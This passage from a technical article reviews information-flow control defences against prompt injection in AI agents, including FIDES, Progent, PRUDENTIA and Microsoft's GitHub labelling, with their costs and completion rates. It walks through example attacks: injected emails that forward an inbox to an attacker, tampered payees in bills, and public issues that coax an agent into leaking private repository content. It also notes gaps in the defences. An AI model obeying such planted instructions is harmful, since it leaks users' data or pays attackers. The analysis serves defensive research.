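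The zero also depends on how the team labelled the data. AgentDojo comes without labels, so Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted whenever at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. Every injection therefore arrived with the correct label, so the result shows that the code enforced its policies correctly, but not that a company would label its own data correctly. For example, Costa and colleagues inferred an email's readers from its address lines, though they acknowledge that somebody may have shared it more widely. They also suggest that a system might relabel a document as trusted once an injection detector has passed it, but then an attack that fooled the detector would be labelled as trusted too.

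The manual check excluded attacks that changed only text, and actions that the policy allowed even in a tainted context, such as sending Slack messages without links. So "none" means that no attack violated the chosen policies, though attackers may still have influenced the agent's text or its permitted actions.

### When labels spread to everything

The standard objection to information-flow control is that labels accumulate. If a model's output inherits every restriction on its input, then by the end of a long task almost all the data is labeled untrusted and hardly anyone is allowed to read it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this label explosion and treats tracking labels through a language model as an open problem. Several systems from 2026 address parts of this problem.

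One approach is to identify which inputs affected the model's output. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined model calls in open-source programs and found that 12–14% of the inputs did not affect the output. Even perfect tracking would therefore remove few labels at any one call, though unnecessary labels add up over many steps.

Sightline estimates influence from attention, the mechanism that moves information between text positions in a transformer. Earlier methods often measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in an input. This sensitivity contains a factor of 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability of the chosen output token, so it almost vanishes when *p* is close to 1, even if the input determined the answer. Attention doesn't have this problem, but a model can attend to text without using it. Sightline therefore learns from labelled examples which kinds of attention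 indicate that the model used the text.

With its threshold set to miss about 1% of real influences, Sightline removed 43.9–65.6% of the unnecessary ones, depending on the model. In an agent with information-flow control, it removed about half of the unnecessary labels, and none of the attackers' calls got past the integrity policy. But the 1% is an average that holds only if new calls resemble those used for calibration, and attackers have an incentive to write text that breaks this condition. Dropping labels on this basis makes the agent more useful, but it replaces part of a deterministic guarantee with a statistical one.

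*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) addresses the opposite error, influence that labels miss. Its auditor, NeuroTaint, looks for paraphrased content, decisions that would change without the untrusted text, and data that returns from memory in a later session. On the paper's own benchmark of 400 scenarios, NeuroTaint had an F1 score, which reflects both missed flows and false alarms, of 0.928, compared with 0.522 for a baseline modelled on FIDES. NeuroTaint examines logs after the run, so it can identify the source of an attack but does not block it.

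Another approach contains the spread by running each part of a task in its own labelled compartment. In Zhou and colleagues' typed agent programs, an agent can hand an untrusted web page to a subagent. As the subagent reads, its label becomes more restrictive, but the main agent's label doesn't change. The subagent then returns its answer in a sealed, labelled value. Unlike a quarantined LLM, the subagent keeps its tools, subject to checks on its own label.

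Since the standard attacks had all failed, Zhou and colleagues simulated a complete hijack by replacing the subagent's entire prompt with the attacker's text. Between 114 and 310 of 735 injections succeeded without policies, depending on the model, and none succeeded with them. This test is better evidence for enforcement than AgentDojo's usual score, because it doesn't depend on the model detecting the attack. Garby and colleagues give machine-checked proofs that their language tracks labels soundly even when agents write and run new code. In AgentDojo's banking setting, attacks on their agent succeeded in two of 1,296 runs.

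Labels must also persist between requests. Girrens and Wang describe an agent that saves an invoice containing an attacker's account number on Monday and is told to pay it on Tuesday. Their system, SPA, stores each result with its label and shows later planners only a description of the result. The account number is still labeled untrusted on Tuesday, so a policy can block the payment. SPA also checks the whole plan before running any of it, including both branches of every condition.

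With GPT-5.4-nano as the model, attacks on SPA succeeded 0.0% of the time on AgentDojo and 0.2% on a version that spreads each task over several requests. Without flow control, the rates were already low, at 0.4% and 0.3%. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that their attack hardly tests delayed injections, so the case for labelled memory still depends mostly on the design. SPA also doesn't reduce the spread of labels, because it carries restrictions from earlier requests over to later ones.

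In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated teams of agents passing labelled data to one another, without using a language model. Sensitive labels spread less when agents communicated directly instead of through intermediaries, and when sensitive tools were concentrated in a few agents. With five agents and four sensitive calls in a 20-call task, routing messages through a central hub raised the share of restricted calls by about five percentage points over an ideal layout. Labels spread even in the ideal layout because the simulation had no way to remove them.

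Gregory and colleagues conclude that agents need declassification as well as good design. Endorsement, like declassification, requires deciding who may relax a label and on what evidence. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that a signature from a known maintainer could justify trusting documentation for a limited purpose, but warns that a signature proves where a document came from, not that its contents are safe.

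## What the protection costs: lost tasks, approvals and upkeep

CaMeL, FIDES and Progent differ most in whether they let untrusted data control what the agent does next. This choice largely determines which tasks the agent can still finish and how often it has to ask a person for help.

### When the instructions are in the email

Costa and colleagues sort tasks by whether the agent must see the data to know what to do. Let *D* be the set of states the user's data might be in, and let ⟦*t*⟧(*d*) be the set of tool-call sequences that complete task *t* when the data is in state *d*. The task is data-independent if

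⋂ ⟦*t*⟧(*d*) ≠ ∅, taken over all *d* in *D*,

meaning that at least one sequence works whatever the data contains. Otherwise it is data-dependent. Posting a summary of recent emails to Slack is data-independent, because the same three calls always work if variables stand in for the text. Creating a calendar entry only if somebody has asked for a meeting is data-dependent.

Suppose the user says "do what Alice's email asks", and Alice wants a summary posted to the user's Slack and an invoice paid. CaMeL's planner can write branches in advance for tasks Alice might want done, but it cannot add a payment later if no branch covers it.

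The FIDES planner can open the email, which taints its context. Under the policies that Costa and colleagues used in their tests, it could still post the summary if the posted message contains no untrusted link, because only the user will read it. The payment would fail. A policy could endorse a choice from a fixed list of jobs, just as it can endorse a yes-or-no answer, but as with CaMeL's branches, somebody must put the job on the list first.

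Progent can do everything on Alice's list, but somebody has to approve the new permissions. Code cannot easily make that decision because the same instruction can be helpful in one context and malicious in another, as *AgentDyn* points out.

Many requests fall in between, such as "Pay the bill in bill-december-2023.txt", an example from *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for injection defences. The user names the action, but the file supplies the amount and the payee. FIDES can treat this request as data-independent because the quarantined LLM extracts both values into variables, but whoever wrote the file still chose the payee. In their AgentDojo tests, Costa and colleagues checked only whether the planner had chosen to make a payment in a trusted context, and ignored the labels on the payment's arguments. FIDES could therefore pay an attacker who had changed the account number in the bill.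 Checking the arguments too would prevent this, but would also block the legitimate payment. The completion rates for FIDES were measured under the more lenient rule.

*AutoDojo* found that defences in general become less effective as requests leave more to outside content.

### How many tasks the agent loses

The averages below give equal weight to AgentDojo's four settings, with no attack under way.

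| Agent | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no policy checks | 84% | 84% |
| Basic agent with policy checks | 42% | 44% |
| FIDES, no policy checks | 61% | 78% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 50% | 61% |

Costa and colleagues report that FIDES with GPT-4o completes 8 percentage points more tasks than a basic planner (50% versus 42%) when both agents have policy checks. FIDES's completion rate is 34 percentage points lower than the unprotected agent's.

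The third row helps distinguish losses caused by hiding data from those caused by policy checks. GPT-4o lost most of its points before any policy applied, because it mixed up variable names or made unnecessary calls. The reasoning model o1 handled variables much better, so hiding data lowered its score by only about six points. The policy checks then lowered it by another 17.

Better models cannot recover all of those 17 points. Costa and colleagues classify only 56% of the banking tasks and 57% of the Slack tasks as data-independent, and FIDES with o1 completed 56% and 54% of all tasks in those two settings. Many of the remaining banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is meant to prevent. In the office and travel settings, at least 90% of tasks are data-independent, so there is more room for improvement.

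Travel is also the one setting where the basic agent with checks did better than FIDES, 73% to 41% with GPT-4o. Many travel tasks use tools that the policies allow even in a tainted context, so the checks didn't block the basic agent on those tasks, while FIDES still had to work with variables. With o1, the gap was smaller, at 75% to 68%.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, cite the FIDES and CaMeL papers for a loss of up to 30% in task completion on AgentDojo. Newer models still complete fewer tasks under protection. *APPA* (2026) presents an information-flow system that helps an agent recover after a policy blocks a step, and tests it with GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash. On the AgentThreatBench benchmark, none of 720 attacks succeeded, and the agents completed 64.2–76.7% of tasks. Matched versions without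 enforcement completed 90.0–92.5%, but 30.0–39.5% of attacks on them succeeded. Enforcement therefore lowered task completion by between 13 and 28 percentage points.

The APPA team left out AgentDojo partly because its tasks end soon after the agent reads something. Testing on such short tasks probably underestimates the loss from information-flow control. In Gregory and colleagues' simulations, the loss grew with the number of tool calls a task needed.

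Agents lost fewer tasks with access control. Shi and colleagues report that Progent kept completion rates close to those of the undefended agent, though their main tests approved every new permission automatically. IsolateGPT and its unisolated counterpart both gave the right final answer in 95% of the tests that required apps to work together, but those tests also granted every permission.

### Delay and money

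IsolateGPT's extra planning delayed about three-quarters of test queries by no more than 30%. But when a query needed several apps, the average time rose from 30 to 65 seconds, and with ten or more apps it rose from 58 to 127 seconds. On a sample of a tenth of the queries, running with isolation cost 1.85 times as much as running without it.

These measurements used GPT-4, which was much slower and more expensive than today's models, so the ratios are more informative than the absolute times. The prototype also started every compartment afresh, which a real product would not need to do. But the times exclude any pause for a person to read a permission dialog, because permissions were automatic.

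*SPIDES* (2026) applies information-flow control to browser agents, using models that include GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5. With this protection, an average task cost $0.37–$1.42, depending on the model, compared with $0.17–$0.66 without it. The agents also opened hidden variables one to three times per task on average, so they often judged that they could not do the task without seeing the contents.

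Roughly doubling the bill matters little if a task saves someone an hour, but more if a company runs millions of small ones.

### Counting approvals

On AgentDojo, only 6% of Progent's policy updates were expansions that needed approval, though Shi and colleagues had permitted non-sensitive, read-only tools in advance. Doing the same in the Alice example would leave only the Slack message and the payment to approve. The 6% is a share of updates, so it doesn't measure how often a user would be asked for approval in a day's work. Most AgentDojo requests state their goals clearly, and vaguer ones would probably need more expansions.

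Kolluri and colleagues argue that the usual comparison of completion rates is unfair to systems like FIDES, because it counts a task as lost when a policy blocks a call but lets the unprotected agent take any action without asking the user. Many real agents do ask for approval, such as GitHub Copilot Chat in Visual Studio Code, which runs read-only tools by itself but asks the user to approve other calls. With information-flow labels, an agent needs to ask only when a call fails a policy check.

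They propose two measures. Let *v*(τ) be the number of calls in a run τ that need approval. For an agent without labels, that is every consequential call. For one with labels, it is every call that fails a check, and a request to endorse data counts as well. With *n* tasks, the measures are:

- **HITL load** (for "human in the loop"): the sum of *v*(τ) over all tasks the agent completes.
- **TCR@*k*** (task completion rate with at most *k* approvals): the number of tasks completed with *v*(τ) ≤ *k*, divided by *n*.

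TCR@0 is thus the share of tasks that the agent finishes alone, while TCR@∞ is the ordinary completion rate with unlimited approvals.

Kolluri and colleagues also built PRUDENTIA, a planner that runs on top of FIDES and tries to avoid needing approval. FIDES doesn't show its planner the policies it enforces, but PRUDENTIA gives the planner each tool's policy and the label on the planner's context. Before opening a variable, the planner has to state why it needs to and list the calls it expects to make afterwards. It can then open the variable and accept the taint, or ask the user to endorse the contents. If a task needs no consequential call after the planner has read the data, asking for endorsement would waste the user's time.

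With GPT-5, the strongest model they tried, the AgentDojo results were:

| Agent | Completed with unlimited approvals | Completed with none | Total approvals (HITL load) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent that asks before every consequential call | 72.3% | 35.1% | 52.0 |
| Basic agent with labels and policy checks | 72.3% | 43.4% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 78.9% | 57.1% | 41.3 |
| PRUDENTIA | 80.0% | 72.7% | 7.3 |

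PRUDENTIA needed fewer than one approval for every ten tasks it completed. It also completed nearly as many tasks without approval as these policies allow, since about four-fifths of AgentDojo's tasks are data-independent. But it depends on a model that plans well. With GPT-4o, PRUDENTIA finished 42.5% of tasks without approval, compared with 50.3% for FIDES, and needed three times as many approvals. It is also the most expensive of the group. Kolluri and colleagues roughly estimate that, with GPT-4o, PRUDENTIA costs 3.9–6.3 cents per task, FIDES 1.5–3.3 cents and the basic agent with labels 0.4–1.1 cents, though they had not tried to reduce costs.

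WASP is a benchmark in which a browser agent works on simulated GitLab and Reddit sites. Attackers diverted the basic agent in 14.6–61.1% of cases, depending on the model and site. PRUDENTIA stopped every attack, needed no approvals, and completed at least as many tasks as the basic agent. The test was easy, however, because the only user tasks were posting a comment and upvoting a post. The agent never had to read what other people had written, so PRUDENTIA could keep all of it hidden.

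The argument for counting approvals is convincing when the alternative is an agent that asks before each consequential action. It is weaker for agents that people allow to act without asking for approval, such as those in Anthropic's auto mode, which relies on detectors. For people who use these agents, the protection means both lost tasks and new interruptions.

### One endorsement or ten approvals

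Kolluri and colleagues illustrate the value of endorsement with a harmless email that contains ten jobs, each needing a consequential call. The user has to approve all ten calls if the planner reads the email without endorsement, but only has to answer one question if they endorse the email.

The saving is large, but so is the harm if the email is malicious. Suppose an attacker has taken over Alice's account and added an eleventh job, forwarding the inbox to Eve. With separate approvals, the user would see a dialog for an email to eve@evil.com and could refuse it. After an endorsement, the planner's context still counts as trusted, so the call goes through without the user's approval. The permitted-flow policy would not stop it either, because PRUDENTIA's rules let a trusted context send data to people outside its permitted readers. Wrongly endorsing the email therefore removes both protections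 for every instruction in it.

Ten separate questions are safer only if the user reads them. People who are prompted often tend to start approving without thinking, which Kolluri and colleagues call confirmation fatigue. Someone who reads one email carefully may do better than someone who clicks through ten dialogs. An endorsement covers only the data the user was asked about, so accepting Alice's list would not make Eve's separate message trusted. One endorsement seems reasonable for a short list of routine jobs from a known sender, but it would be hard to justify for a long document with many contributors, or where one of the jobs could move a lot of money.

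PRUDENTIA does not offer the same shortcut for declassification. Kolluri and colleagues argue that the user should judge each call, because whether to release private data depends on the recipient and the message.

None of these experiments involved real users. The approval counts are based on a person approving every call in a successful run, and the finding that no AgentDojo attack succeeded depends on that person refusing every malicious call. The counts also leave out failed tasks, in which the agent often kept attempting calls that the policy blocked. A real user would have seen some of those requests. Having fewer security prompts does not necessarily mean having fewer prompts overall, because a company may still want a person to catch the model's ordinary mistakes.

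### Who writes the labels and policies

Someone also has to write and maintain the rules. For AgentDojo, Costa and colleagues assigned one of three policies to each of 27 tools and labelled the data those tools returned. A company would have to do this for its own tools and update the labels and policies as the tools change. Progent's model-written policies reduce this work, but people still write the fixed rules.

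Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (20 May 2026) announced an experimental version of FIDES for Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. Developers label each data source and state what each tool accepts, and the framework then tracks the labels and checks tool calls. Microsoft advises against using FIDES when all data comes from one trusted source and all output goes to one trusted place, or when the agent has no tools that could do damage.

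The default settings in Microsoft's framework favour convenience. If a developer forgets to label a tool, the framework treats its output as trusted and public, so an attacker's text from that tool would not taint the context. Progent does the opposite and blocks any call that no rule allows. Developers soon notice a missing rule in Progent because a task breaks, but they may not notice a missing label until an attack succeeds. Microsoft lists its default as a limitation and has asked developers whether the framework should treat unlabelled tools as untrusted instead.

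In June, Microsoft's *Information-flow control* described prototypes that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that lets agents use a server's tools without custom code for each one. Microsoft and GitHub extended GitHub's MCP server to attach labels to its results. They also added an experimental option to GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent, that tracks those labels and checks tool calls. At release, the option covered only some of the GitHub server's tools and no other MCP servers.

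Labels do nothing unless the agent's software enforces them. According to its documentation, the label package *ifc* (pkg.go.dev, 2026) only defines the labels, and a separate service enforces them.

Microsoft released a gateway that adds labels for servers that do not supply them. Whoever sets it up has to describe the format of each tool's results, write a function that works out their labels, and write or choose a policy. Some policies can look up current information, which reduces upkeep. One for Microsoft Teams fetches a channel's member list before each message and prompts the user when any member is not allowed to read the content. Inferring labels and policies from the hints that MCP tools can carry, such as that a tool only reads data, takes less work but is less precise.

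GitHub's labels follow a simple rule that marks content from public repositories as public and untrusted, and content from private repositories as private and trusted. This stops a known attack in which a stranger posts an issue in a public repository asking the agent to copy material from a private one. Once the agent has read both, its context is untrusted and private, so the policy forbids it from posting publicly.

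But a repository that few people can read may still contain text that is unsafe to obey. An employee may paste in a customer's bug report or copy code from the internet, and an attacker may take over a contractor's account. If the agent reads an injection from such a file, its context is still labeled trusted. The policy as Microsoft describes it blocks public posts only from contexts that are both untrusted and private, so it would not stop the agent from publishing the repository's secrets. The rule is also too strict with public projects, because it labels their documentation untrusted even when the user maintains it. More accurate labels would have to record who wrote each piece of text and where they got it, which a repository's privacy setting does not show.
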